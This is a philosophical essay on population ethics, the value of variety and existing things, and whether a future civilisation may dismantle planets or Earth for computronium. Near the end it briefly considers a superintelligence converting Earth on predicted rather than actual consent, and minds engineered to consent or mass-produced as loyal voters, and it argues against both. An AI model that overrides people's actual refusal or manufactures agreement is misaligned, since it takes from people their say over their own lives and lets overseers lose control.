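Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety requires making somebody's life worse without making anyone else's better. In a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill replies that Variety is better because of the pattern of value in the world, and that strictly ruling out such claims would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond their contribution to wellbeing. He adds that when we choose a varied life over a repeated best moment, nobody can object to the life as a whole on behalf of the moments that fall short of the best.

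The first reply should satisfy people who already value things besides wellbeing, but a hedonist can accept the ban. The second requires treating all beings as parts of one collective life. A reader of the newsletter summary thought that this gets the point of wellbeing wrong, since my happiness is good for my sake even if a stranger has felt something similar.

Other critics doubted that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. A symmetrical version of the Saturation View implies that they are, because varied suffering fills more of the landscape. MacAskill weakly shares that intuition, but points out that the view could treat all suffering as a single type, so its variety would make no difference.

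This leaves a more serious difficulty, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against his view. If suffering saturates, adding to it matters less and less. In the toy model, 18 units of suffering of the top-middle type lower the world's value by 4.5, but another 18 lower it by only 0.64. Adding a trillion tortured lives and one barely good one could therefore improve a world that already contains enough suffering. Treating all suffering as one type does not help, because existing suffering of other kinds would then make a new kind of torture count for less. If suffering instead added up without limit, a minuscule chance of enough extra suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. A theory on which copies of agony hardly count would also give the designers of hedonium too little reason to be careful.

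A reader named Vitalik raised the problem of inequality. Suppose a billion people have equally good, fairly similar lives, and some extra resources turn up. The view might imply that one person should get them all, because life as a wealthy tycoon would be something new. MacAskill accepts this implication, but only if the money changes what the person's experiences are like, because wellbeing is not part of a type. He compares it to thinking that an unequal world with great art could be better than an equal world with none. When variety stays the same, inequality never makes the world better, and a version of the view that gives priority to the worse off would always rank the more equal distribution higher.

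That comparison is reasonable when the new thing is valuable. The newsletter reader imagined a harder case, in which one person eating the first M&M in history outweighs perfect bliss for any number of people, because bliss of that kind is already common. Such cases are extremely rare on the nearly linear curve MacAskill prefers, but any view on which copies lose almost all their value has to allow them in principle.

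The value of creating someone could also depend on distant lives, such as those of ancient Egyptians or aliens, which might seem strange. MacAskill replies that only similar lives matter. If two populations contain no similar lives, their values simply add, so the dependence is much milder than on the average view. He also thinks the dependence is plausible where it does arise. If trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, that would be a reason to create something else.

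An infinite universe is more troublesome because, if it is varied enough, every kind of experience already happens infinitely often, every region of the landscape is full, and nothing anyone does can add value. MacAskill grants that we may well live in such a universe. We could accept that our actions add no value, or measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Each good experience would then add an infinitesimal amount of value, enough to rank our options. MacAskill leans towards using hyperreals.

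However, this reply leads back to the monoculture in the kind of universe it is meant for. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1), adding a small amount d to an intensity x raises the value by about d/(1 + x)². When x is infinite and d is finite, the millionth copy adds practically as much as the first, because a million finite additions barely change x in relative terms. A civilisation with finite resources would then gain the most by finding the single best kind of experience and repeating it, using variety only to break ties.

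### Diversity as one value among others

On the Saturation View, variety changes how much each experience is worth. Variety could instead be a separate good, weighed against wellbeing. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) uses three thought experiments to examine whether diversity has value of its own, and how much.

In the first thought experiment, the universe is about to end, and humanity can save three objects in an indestructible capsule that nobody will ever open. Baum and Owe would rather save a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. This preference might reflect attachment to human civilisation, so they replace the objects with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, about which we know only that they differ. Baum and Owe still prefer one of each, and conclude that at least some diversity is valuable in itself. They are much less sure when the capsule has to hold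 three people in excruciating pain, but tentatively think it better for all three to feel the same kind of pain.

The second is a box that maximises the diversity of whatever someone puts into it and changes nothing else. It tests whether there can be too much diversity. Baum and Owe are somewhat drawn to a moderate amount, but suspect that this preference comes from aesthetic taste and from the difficulty of imagining very complex systems, so they tentatively favour more diversity. They also find that the definition of diversity matters. With 100 objects, they would choose 80 to 90 types over 100, so that some types have several members and the overall pattern is less uniform.

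The third case comes closest to the argument for conversion. A genie offers to rearrange the whole cosmos into whatever has the most value, and maximising wellbeing might mean repeating one small pattern everywhere. One of the two would let the genie do this, using diversity only to break ties between otherwise equally good arrangements. The other would give up a little wellbeing for diversity. Both consider diversity a weak value compared with others.

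Giving diversity a small separate value does little to protect against uniform conversion. Suppose the varied life of a region is worth 1 unit of wellbeing plus 10 units for its diversity. Replacing it with a million units of identical bliss loses the 10 units of diversity value and gains 999,999 units of wellbeing. The Saturation View rules out this exchange, at least when there are enough copies, because it limits how much the copies can be worth. Anyone who opposes a monoculture for the sake of variety therefore has to defend a ceiling like MacAskill's or give diversity far more weight than Baum and Owe do.

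### Heteric welfarism

Some critics think that the monoculture problem arises only because MacAskill imagines copying individuals. Friendship may require people who differ, in which case copies of one person would have either false friendships or dull company. On theories that count real relationships as part of wellbeing, the best thing to copy would be a whole community. A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up post sees nothing obviously wrong with that and would not mind a universe filled with copies of an improved Earth.

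Livermore (2024) tests this response with a thought experiment in *Valuing Diversity*. A civilisation sends out ships carrying frozen embryos, and each ship founds a permanent colony of about a million people around another star. Giving every ship genetically identical founders is much cheaper, so the Identical Plan produces more colonies than the Unique Plan, in which every population is different. Livermore assumes that the extra colonies more than make up for the greater risk of a shared weakness, and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere. Everyone has real friends, and the Identical Plan yields more total wellbeing. Anyone who still sees something better in the Unique Plan values diversity for its own sake.

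Livermore calls the resulting theory heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different". It holds that a world with more diverse subjective experience is better, other things being equal, and that diversity counts alongside the amount of wellbeing and its fair distribution. A landscape that nobody experiences adds nothing, however varied it is. Livermore compares diversity to equality, which is also a feature of a whole population and need not be part of anyone's experience. The comparison is a useful addition to MacAskill's reply to Thornley, because many people who say that variety benefits nobody do care about equality.

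Heteric welfarism counts diversity only among good experiences and treats suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare. Livermore limits it this way because, if rarity alone mattered, an unusual torment could be better than a common but happy life. Livermore is also cautious about using diversity to decide how to treat people who already exist. If a scarce medicine could save either some members of a small, unusual culture or the same number from a large, uniform one, diversity favours the small culture, but equal respect for persons may outweigh it. The case for considering diversity is stronger when the choice is about who will come into existence.

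### Measuring diversity

All of these views need some way to tell how diverse a population is. Baum and Owe start from a definition by Andy Stirling that combines the number of categories, how evenly things are spread among them, and how different the categories are. The economist Martin Weitzman used only the differences. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, showed how to build a measure for a whole collection from the distances between pairs of its members, and Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve*, applied it to the world's fifteen species of crane. The diversity of a set S is

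V(S) = max over i in S of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)],

where d(i, S without i) is the distance from member i to its nearest relative among the others. A set with one member gets a fixed starting value.

In Weitzman's genetic data, the black crowned crane is 399 units from the whooping crane and 86 from the grey crowned crane, and the grey crowned and whooping cranes are 371 apart. As a pair, the black crowned and whooping cranes have a diversity of 399 above the starting value. Adding the grey crowned crane raises this by 86, its distance to its nearest relative in the set, for a total of 485. Adding the species in a different order can give 457, but the formula uses the larger total. A population identical to one already in the set is at distance zero from it and adds nothing, so by this measure a planet covered with copies of one mind is exactly as diverse as that mind alone.

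Protecting the rarest species does not always preserve the most diversity. The only wild flock of whooping cranes had about 150 birds, and Weitzman put the species' risk of extinction within fifty years at 35%, against 1% for the sandhill crane. But the sandhill crane, unlike the whooping crane, has no close relatives, so a small improvement in its chances of survival protected more than twice as much expected diversity as the same improvement for the whooping crane.

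Nehring and Puppe (2003) measure a set's diversity by the number and weight of the different features its members have. They show that distances between pairs of members determine the result only in special cases, such as when the features form a hierarchy. Nobody has either kind of data for experiences. Livermore thinks we can still make rough judgements, for instance that a horse's experience is closer to a cat's than to an octopus's.

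We also have to decide whether to compare experiences or whole lives. In one of Livermore's examples, two worlds contain the same nine experiences, three each of X, Y and Z. In one world, all three people live through X, Y and Z in turn. In the other, each person gets a different combination. The worlds are equally diverse if we compare experiences, but if we compare lives, the first contains only copies. Livermore prefers to compare lives, while MacAskill leans towards experiences. This choice could determine whether a planet of identical minds, each with an enormous range of experiences, counts as a monoculture.

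### Variety and the case for conversion

The arguments for variety so far count against filling a planet with copies, but not against rearranging the planet. To see this in the toy grid, suppose that life on Earth corresponds to the 18 units divided between two types, worth 5.85, and that somebody proposes to replace it with an enormous quantity of something else.

| Replacement | Reach | Most it could be worth | Change from 5.85 |
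|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a corner type | 4 cells | Just under 4 | At least 32% worse |
| Copies of the top-middle type | 6 cells | Just under 6 | At most 3% better |
| The top-middle and bottom-middle types together | 9 cells | Just under 9 | Up to 54% better |

Converting matter into copies of a corner type makes the world worse even if it multiplies wellbeing a billionfold, while converting it into a mixture can be a large improvement. Leitl made the same point about the atoms in Paul's body, and he may have been right. All the animals on Earth share an evolutionary history and depend on similar chemistry, but a designer of minds need not be limited by either.

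MacAskill draws a conclusion of this kind himself. He thinks a future of only joyful and highly diverse lives could still miss most of the value available if all of those lives were human or descended from humans, with no AI or alien-like forms among them. Livermore likewise sees a reason to create synthetic organisms and conscious artificial intelligence, perhaps even at some risk, because they might experience the world in new ways. Heteric welfarism often supports protecting endangered species, but it does not favour existing species over equally varied replacements.

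Valuing variety does change how a civilisation should convert matter. If many separate groups each looked for the best possible life, they might all settle on the same one and produce a monoculture that none of them wanted. MacAskill suggests they would do better to agree to live differently, since variety would be a good they all share. A civilisation using starlight could follow that advice without touching the Earth, and its new minds would add to the variety already here.

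Whether variety gives a civilisation a reason to spare the Earth afterwards depends on which experiences it can reproduce. If nobody knows how to recreate a bat's experience, or an octopus's, then destroying the animals would eliminate those kinds of experience. But once a civilisation could run every kind of earthly experience in large numbers somewhere else, the originals would add almost nothing to variety, and neither MacAskill's view nor Livermore's would give them any special protection.

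## Counting the value of what already exists

If a civilisation could reproduce all of Earth's kinds of experience elsewhere, any reason to keep the Earth would have to come from existing value, the value a thing has as the particular thing it is. Premise 4 assumes that this value is absent or too small to matter.

### Cohen's defence of existing value

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. He was on the political left, and his conservatism concerned statues, colleges and human beings, not political parties.

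Suppose a museum could grind up a fine statue and use the material to make a slightly better one. In Cohen's view, anyone who would do this happily is treating the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", caring about its beauty but not about the statue itself. Cohen thinks we should also value the statue as the particular valuable thing it is, and he calls this particular value. Personal value comes instead from a thing's relation to someone, as when a woman keeps her wedding dress although she could easily buy a finer one. Cohen also mentions, more briefly, the idea that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything.

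The bias has limits. A large enough improvement can justify replacing something, though we should still regret the loss, and Cohen held that justice always takes priority. The philosopher Ralf Bader puts the rule into a formula in his review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other* (2013). If an existing thing has intrinsic value x and particular value Δ(x), we should replace it with something of intrinsic value y only if

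y − x > Δ(x).

With x = 100 and Δ(x) = 50, a replacement worth 130 isn't good enough, but one worth 160 is.

Cohen's examples involve modest improvements, but advocates of conversion promise enormous ones, so whether Cohen's bias protects the Earth depends heavily on the size of Δ. The civilisation considered earlier already uses a million times our present resources. If value is linear, the bias stops it from dismantling the Earth only if the Earth's particular value is at least 600 times what our present resources produce. On the concave formula, a particular value of about a thousandth of what our present resources produce would be enough.

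### Explaining the bias

Bader doubts that extra value explains why some things are irreplaceable, because the replacement will also have particular value once it exists. If particular value is always half of intrinsic value, the replacement worth 130 will count for 195 once it exists, against 150 for the original. We should then oppose the exchange beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. We could also end up keeping the worse replacement. The one worth 160 would have been the right choice at the start, but if somebody has already made the one worth 130, we should keep it, since 195 is more than 160. By the same reasoning, we would have reason to conserve a planet of computronium once somebody had built it.

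Bader finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect. Jacob Nebel develops a version of this idea in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021). He agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not only their value, but denies that this alone rules out replacing them. Suppose you treasure a dress because Princess Diana owned it, and you lose it while acquiring another of her dresses that is just as good. It isn't obvious that you have much to regret. Cohen's principle also seems to cover too much, since nobody needs to preserve a chalk drawing on a pavement forever, or hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available.

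Nebel proposes that we have reason to preserve something if it is worth caring about for its own sake and if continuing to exist is good for it. People meet both conditions, but pleasures don't, because a pleasure is good for whoever feels it and has no good of its own. Nebel also relies on the common view that existing can't be better for someone than never having existed. If that is right, caring about people for their own sake gives us a reason to keep them alive but no reason to create others. His account therefore explains why existing people take priority without assigning them extra value that their replacements would also have.

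It also implies that if pleasures are replaceable, a civilisation could keep deleting its hedonium to make room for a better kind, and nothing would count against this unless the hedonium contained minds worth caring about for their own sake. Such minds would have the same protection against replacement as people do.

Some philosophers explain Cohen's cases without any general bias towards what exists. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use the material to make an even better statue of Eve. He shouldn't, according to Cohen's principle. Suppose instead that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* without touching *David*, and wants to destroy the new statue at once to make something better. The case for saving *Eve* seems much weaker, although it exists just as much as *David* does. Pugh and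 his colleagues conclude that a shared history with an object often matters more than its mere existence.

Such explanations make it easier for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, to accept many of Cohen's verdicts. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that a consequentialist can treat historical significance as valuable in itself. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people grow attached to things in their lives and find it painful to lose them. Both explanations strongly favour keeping the Earth, which has a long history and billions of people attached to it. Only the first could also favour keeping a planet in another galaxy, which has a history but nobody to miss it.

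### The charge of status quo bias

A sceptic can reply that we prefer existing things merely because we are used to them. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord describe a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the group with the reliable supply chose to keep what they had, and so did 58% of the other group. Fewer than 6% of each group chose what the other had. So many people in both groups are unlikely to have already had the service that suited them best.

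Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction is asked whether it would be good to change it in the other. If they oppose both changes, they must think the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. That would be a lucky coincidence, so they have to explain it. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence and argue that most people who oppose raising it can't give a good enough explanation.

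The test can be applied to a proposal to dismantle Mercury, one of the seven planets in the solar system on which nobody has found life. If a critic objects, we ask her whether it would be good to add an eighth lifeless planet, perhaps one assembled from rubble. If she says no, and her objection was that the solar system has the right number of lifeless planets, she has to explain why seven is better than six or eight.

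But she can reply that she never cared about the number. Dismantling Mercury would destroy something that exists, whereas declining to build another planet would not. Nebel gives essentially this reply in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015). If Cohen is right, a preference for the status quo can be a rational response to the value of existing things. Nebel recalls the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. Job has good reason to wish he still had the first ones, even if the new children are just as good.

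Bostrom and Ord also propose a stronger version, the double reversal test, in which we consider whether we would act to cancel out a natural change, and whether we would undo that action once the change had gone away. Suppose that a collision is about to destroy Venus. The critic might want to divert the incoming object, but she has no reason to restore the number of dead planets by building a substitute. The test does not apply here, because no substitute makes up for the loss of Venus.

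The reversal test is still useful because, to answer it, the critic has to say whether she values an amount or a particular thing. If she says that the solar system has just the right amount of wilderness, she has the burden that Bostrom and Ord describe. They also accept that the test is less decisive about very large changes, and turning a whole planet into computers is one. Someone might think that mining some of Mercury would be good and using all of it would be bad, without thinking that the present amount of mining, zero, is ideal.

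Nebel calls his defence only partial, since the reason to keep a thing may be weaker than the reason to change it. He also doesn't think that being the status quo is a reason in itself. He imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, and doubts that Parliament has any reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now. Nebel's reply therefore supports keeping Mercury only if the planet has some value beyond already being there.

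### Whether a lifeless place has value

Most of the matter available for conversion is in places where nothing lives. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that as intelligent machines spread through space, a shrinking fraction of their territory would be undeveloped frontier. He expected competition to push them to keep refining how they used the matter they already had.

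Nebel thinks we have reason to preserve distant planets, even if destroying them would make way for more beautiful ones. He uses this judgement to argue against the view that only things we value have a claim to be kept, since we can hardly be attached to planets we know nothing about. But on his own theory, a planet has such a claim only if things can be good or bad for it. Nebel is inclined to think they can, and says that destroying a sculpture is bad for the sculpture. Many people will find this hard to accept for a lifeless planet, which has no purpose, health or point of view.

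The American philosopher Holmes Rolston offered a different basis in a 1986 essay on preserving natural value in the solar system. He saw value in the processes that form planets and moons, because the same creative forces lie behind everything in the universe, including life. He therefore argued that we should respect what those processes have made, even where they have produced no life. One of his rules was to respect any natural place distinctive enough to deserve a proper name. Tony Milligan later defended the value of lifeless worlds too, partly for the beauty of their landscapes. Baum and Owe count him among the writers who call it geocentric to judge other worlds by standards developed on Earth.

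Rolston's argument applies to some places better than others. Saturn's moon Titan has rain, rivers and lakes of liquid methane, so dismantling it would interrupt many active processes. Mercury has been fairly quiet for billions of years, so the argument for preserving it has to rest mostly on what past processes left behind. Rolston also needs to explain why civilisations should not count among the universe's creative forces. If a river system on Titan is valuable because nature produced it, someone could say the same of a swarm of computers whose builders evolved on a planet. Rolston's defenders would have to say that the absence of design matters, rather than creativity in general.

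Robert Sparrow, in a 1999 article on the ethics of terraforming (making another planet habitable), looked instead at the character of the people who would do it. He thought that remaking a planet would reveal two vices, insensitivity to its beauty and hubris about our place in the universe. These charges apply at least as well to conversion, because dismantling Mars would destroy even the mountains that terraforming would leave. However, a civilisation might study Mars for ten thousand years, come to love it, and dismantle it with regret for the sake of a trillion new lives. It would be hard to accuse that civilisation of failing to notice what it was destroying. If dismantling Mars would still be wrong, the reason must be something about Mars rather than the character of the people dismantling it.

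Untouched bodies also hold a record of the solar system's early history. On Earth, weather and the movement of the continents have destroyed nearly all the rock from the first half-billion years. The Moon has kept much more of its early crust, and geologists have used rocks from the Apollo missions to date the asteroid impacts that formed some of its great basins. Many asteroids have changed even less and contain material from before the planets existed.

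Recording a planet before taking it apart, with only one bit for each atom, would take about twenty kilograms of memory for every kilogram of planet. This is because a kilogram of rock contains around 2 × 10²⁵ atoms, and Sandberg estimated that molecular memory could store 10²⁴ bits per kilogram. The record could be compressed enormously, since most rock repeats the same few crystal patterns. But to make it small enough to be worth the trouble, someone would have to decide which irregularities to keep, and the discarded ones might have helped answer questions that nobody had thought of yet. This is a good reason to study a planet thoroughly before using it, but a weaker reason to keep it forever, because each further discovery about the same dead rock is likely to matter less than the last.

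Baum and Owe doubt that we should preserve the whole cosmos in its present form. They accept that natural processes may have some value but think that turning at least a large part of the cosmos into something better would be worth more. Their main reason is that, since it is almost unthinkable that turning the Earth into another dead planet would be good, turning dead planets into Earths, or into something better, clearly would be. They also point out that if an alien landscape is valuable for its beauty, a powerful enough technology could make it more beautiful.

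The comparison shows that a living planet is better than a dead one. It doesn't show that we may destroy the dead one to get it, since Cohen's principle would explain equally well why we should not ruin the Earth. The point about beauty has the same gap, because a more beautiful landscape would still not be the original. But Baum and Owe need only claim that the gain is larger than whatever existing value a dead planet has. That seems right for an ordinary planet among billions of similar ones, provided that what replaces it is as valuable as a living world. How many such places to leave alone is a separate question about dividing resources.

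### Replacing the Earth with a simulation

Someone who wants to turn the Earth's matter into a computer but regrets losing the Earth might propose simulating it first. In the most appealing version, everyone would wake up in a perfect copy of the world they knew, running on a small part of that computer.

The philosopher Robert Elliot's 1982 article *Faking Nature* discusses a similar promise. A company wants to mine some coastal dunes and offers to restore them afterwards so well that nobody could tell the difference. Elliot thinks the restored dunes would still be worth less because they lack the right origin, just as a perfect forgery of a painting is worth less than the original because the wrong person made it. The value of a wild place depends partly on an unbroken history that nobody designed. Elliot accepts that restoring damaged dunes is better than leaving them in ruins, but he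 denies that the promise to restore them makes up for digging.

The comparison with art needs some support, because a painting's origin matters to us largely because the painting is someone's achievement, and the dunes are not. Still, Elliot's point about history doesn't require an artist. People care whether a fossil is real, even when a cast is perfect. A simulated Earth would be a much bigger break with the past than replanted dunes, which at least contain sand and grass.

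Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from the same 1974 book as his utility monster, concerns the people instead of the place. The machine gives you whatever experiences you choose while you float in a tank, and you forget that you plugged in. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things and not only seem to do them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If he is right, we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

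But a shared simulation could give people much of what Nozick's machine takes away. If the simulated people are conscious, they can have real friends, keep real promises and do real harm, and a simulated mathematician can prove a real theorem. Only Nozick's third reason clearly still applies. Status quo bias may explain some of our reluctance to enter the machine. When Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 what they would do if they learned they had been living in such a machine, nearly half said they would rather stay than return to real life.

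Some people will argue that only patterns and experiences matter, because a human body constantly exchanges atoms with its surroundings through food and breath, and nobody mourns the ones that leave. On this view, a person must be something like a pattern that the atoms temporarily carry, and a pattern can move to a computer without loss. The same argument could be made about a forest or a city.

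This argument shows that no particular atoms are essential to a person, but it doesn't show that a copy is as good as the original, because a living body replaces its atoms in one continuous process. Scanning a planet and then destroying it is more like copying a person and then killing the original. A gradual conversion is harder to judge. Cohen describes a man who keeps replacing defective pieces of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and calls the scene ghastly. Pugh and colleagues doubt that it is. If the man stays alive and awake throughout and wants the new parts, it is difficult to say what he has lost that he should regret.

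The pattern theorist's reply also has to fit with the rest of the argument for conversion, which needs each copy of a happy mind to add to the total. Copies can add up and still be interchangeable, just as banknotes can. But Nebel's example of something we can swap without regret is a ten-dollar bill, which is valuable only for what we can do with it. The pattern theorist has to hold that people are just as interchangeable even though they are valuable in themselves, and the fact that our atoms come and go doesn't establish that.

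### Rucker's objection

The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker (2008) criticized a plan from science fiction in which machines grind up the Earth to make computronium and then run a virtual Earth, or "Vearth", on it. He argued that a blade of grass is already a set of tiny machines computing a blade of grass, so replacing it with a computer that simulates one is pointless. He developed the idea in an essay, *The Great Awakening*, the same year. Rucker compared the plan to filling in wetlands to build a cinema that shows nature films.

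As part of his objection, Rucker argues that nature's computations have no shortcuts, so an accurate virtual Earth would need a computer about as big as the Earth. If so, converting the Earth to simulate it would leave no matter for anything else. A simulation that used less computing would have to leave things out. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human mind, simulating the brains of all eight billion people would take less than a quadrillionth of the computing he thought one star could power. The forests, oceans and rocks could then be little more than scenery, computed when someone looked at them. This would be enough for someone who thinks that only human experience matters, but anyone who values the forest would have lost it, and so would the animals unless the simulation included their minds.

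Rucker also claims that every particle is already computing at the maximum possible rate. But this computation may have no value. There is no good reason to think that a stone feels anything, and the jostling of its atoms computes only the stone's next state. Nobody supplies an input or reads the output. Rucker partly concedes this when he says that matter does not need optimising and that we lack the input and output. An advocate of computronium could reply that supplying them is the whole purpose of rearranging the matter.

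The claim also gives Rucker no reason to value grass over a stone, or over the computronium that might replace it. If all matter computes equally well, his affection for grass must rest on something other than the quantity of computation. But his argument does work against people who treat computation as good in itself, as some early enthusiasts did. They have to say which computations count, and once they do, they are no longer arguing from physics alone. Rucker preferred a reader's proposal to keep nature and add to it, for instance by giving each living cell its own molecule-sized computer.

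### What follows for starlight, dead planets and the Earth

| Position | Starlight | Lifeless planet | Inhabited Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the amount of value counts | Collect it | Dismantle it if the gain exceeds the cost | Convert it on the same terms |
| Cohen's bias | Collect it | Dismantle it only for a gain larger than its particular value | Keep it unless the gain is enormous |
| Nebel's account | Collect it | Depends on whether anything can be good for a planet | Strong reason to keep its people and other beings worth caring about |
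| Rolston's respect for natural processes | Take care where the materials come from | Leave it alone if it is distinctive | Leave it alone |
| Only patterns and experiences matter | Collect it | Record anything useful, then dismantle it | Copy the minds, then convert it |

Starlight is about as replaceable as anything. Light leaving the Sun has no history worth preserving, and capturing it does not harm it. The losses would come from the equipment. The least demanding plan uses a tenth of the asteroid belt, which contains some of the oldest and least altered material in the solar system, so a civilisation should choose that tenth with care. Enclosing other stars would also remove them from the night sky, which has personal value for many people.

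The existing value of a lifeless planet is a reason to hesitate before dismantling it, but probably not a decisive one. Mercury's record and history count for something, and a civilisation that needed only a little more power should leave the planet alone. But dismantling the first planet could multiply the usable light by about 1,200, and anyone who refuses a gain that large for Mercury's sake must think a dead planet matters a great deal. Dismantling the other planets too would be harder to justify, because each would add far less and some, with their moons, are much more remarkable than Mercury.

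The Earth has nearly every feature that these theories count as a reason to keep something. It has a long history, people are attached to it, and it is full of beings for whom destruction would be bad. Even someone who cares only about patterns and experiences would have to be confident that the copies would be conscious before giving up the originals. They would also gain very little from taking that risk if the other planets were already in use. Someone who thinks that value is linear, and that existing things have only a modest claim to be kept, could still favour converting the Earth, unless there are things that nobody may do to its inhabitants without their consent.

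## Whose consent is needed

According to premise 5, an agent ought to bring about the best outcome. Hardly anyone believes this when the best outcome requires killing an innocent person. In a standard example, a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and could save them all by killing a healthy visitor for her organs. Five survivors are better than one, but most people think the surgeon must not do it. Philosophers call a rule against such acts a constraint, because it limits what someone may do to others even to achieve a better result.

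### Constraints against killing

One defence of constraints appeals to what the philosopher John Rawls called the separateness of persons. Someone who puts up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache gets the benefit of their own discomfort. When the surgeon kills the visitor, five other people benefit, and nothing they gain compensates her for her death. Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a whole society like one person, who can sensibly trade one part of life against another. In the Earth case, the people who die would get nothing from the pleasures of the minds that replace them.

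The fact that people are separate doesn't by itself rule out every such trade, since most people accept taxes that take from some to help others. The defence also depends on the claim that certain things, including a person's life, are not for others to sacrifice.

Failing to create a life also seems very different from ending one. Deciding not to have a child wrongs nobody, even if the child would have been happy, but killing a child wrongs him terribly. On the total view, both lower the sum by roughly one happy life, apart from the grief and fear that a killing causes. The distinction makes a constraint easier to defend in the Earth case than in the surgeon's. Five people die if the surgeon does nothing, whereas nobody dies if a civilisation leaves the Earth alone, and the minds it could have run never exist.

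Utilitarians reply that constraints let greater losses happen. If killing is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid killing one person even when killing them would stop someone else from killing five. Sparing the Earth might also mean that 6 × 10²¹ minds never live, which the total view counts as a loss whether or not anyone exists to complain. Defenders of constraints answer that the visitor has a claim against the surgeon, and that danger to other people doesn't weaken it.

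An absolute constraint is hard to accept when the stakes are high enough, so many philosophers favour one with a threshold. Suppose killing is permissible only if it prevents more than a million deaths for each person killed. Converting the Earth fails this test because it prevents no deaths. If uncreated lives counted as deaths, it would pass easily, with about 750 billion minds gained for each person killed. Someone with this moderate view therefore has to decide whether never being created is a loss to anyone, and the exact threshold hardly matters.

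A civilisation could change the answer by creating the minds first and then discovering that it needed the Earth to keep them running. Because those minds would already exist and would die without the conversion, a moderate might have to allow it, though whoever created more minds than the other planets could support would deserve much of the blame.

### Asking everyone alive

Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, which is why a surgeon may cut open a willing patient. Some people might volunteer for conversion. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as a simulation of their brain, and anyone who agrees might see conversion as a way to continue living in a different form.

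Volunteers can give away only what is theirs, and nearly all the useful material is rock that they share with everyone who refuses. Even if only one person in a million refused, that would be about 8,000 people. About a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen, and nobody thinks a small child can consent to converting the planet's matter.

Suppose, though, that everyone agrees except one woman. She has a claim not to be killed and a separate claim not to lose the Earth. The others can respect the first by giving her a comfortable habitat elsewhere. The second is weaker, because the Earth is not hers alone and eight billion people want to use it differently. Giving each person a veto would also tempt people to bluff, since someone who didn't much mind leaving could hold out for a large share of the gain.

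Governments face a similar problem when one landowner blocks a railway, and they usually take the land and pay its market price. This works tolerably well because the owner can buy a similar house nearby. But the only inhabited planet has no market price, and the dead cannot be compensated. Economists sometimes use a weaker standard, the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Conversion would pass easily on its advocates' figures, but the winners would not have to compensate anyone.

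Actual compensation might satisfy the woman if she came to like her new home. If she sincerely believes that nothing could make up for losing the Earth, the others would have to remove her by force, perhaps for 0.06% more output. Her veto over her own death is easy to defend, and although her veto over the planet is more doubtful, the others would gain so little by overriding it that they would have a poor excuse for doing so.

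### Hypothetical consent, representatives and majorities

Doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim because she would agree if she could. They rely on this prediction only while she can't speak, and they have to stop if she wakes up and refuses. An advocate of conversion might argue that people would also agree if they understood how good the result would be, and that a superintelligence could predict this and act at once. But people on Earth can answer for themselves, so a prediction that they would agree is a good reason to explain the plan to them and then ask.

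Philosophers also use a more abstract form of hypothetical consent, in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. The result depends on whom the veil covers. If it covers only the eight billion people now alive, each knows she would be killed and has an obvious reason to refuse. If it also covers the 6 × 10²¹ extra minds, her chance of being one of the present humans is about one in 750 billion, and she will almost certainly do better by choosing conversion. The veil can't settle the dispute, because the second version treats uncreated minds as people with a stake in being created, which defenders of the constraint deny.

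Representatives can agree to many things on behalf of others, as governments do when they sign treaties that most of their citizens never read. Their authority has limits. A father may consent to an operation that his daughter needs, but not to her death for the benefit of the neighbours' children. Likewise, a government that agreed to the death of its whole population would no longer represent it. Representatives could more plausibly approve the use of starlight or a lifeless planet, because their citizens would give up only a share in a common resource.

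Majority voting suits questions that a group has to settle together, such as which side of the road to drive on. People's lives are not a common resource, so a vote of five billion to three billion would not entitle the majority to the minority's bodies. Digital minds would also make such a vote easy to rig. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. At the 38 watts per mind that Bostrom's older figures imply, eight billion loyal voters would need about 300 gigawatts, less than 2% of the power humanity uses now, so someone could manufacture a majority long before anyone could dismantle a planet.

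### Agreement by design and refusal by evolution

A designer could also build minds that agree to whatever happens to them. Bostrom and Shulman don't object in general to giving an AI particular motivations, and they want any AI that can judge its own creation to be likely to approve of it. But they deny that informed consent reliably protects even an AI as capable as a human adult, because a designer might have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant mind might copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also advise against creating minds that will probably have wretched lives, even if those minds would endorse having been created.

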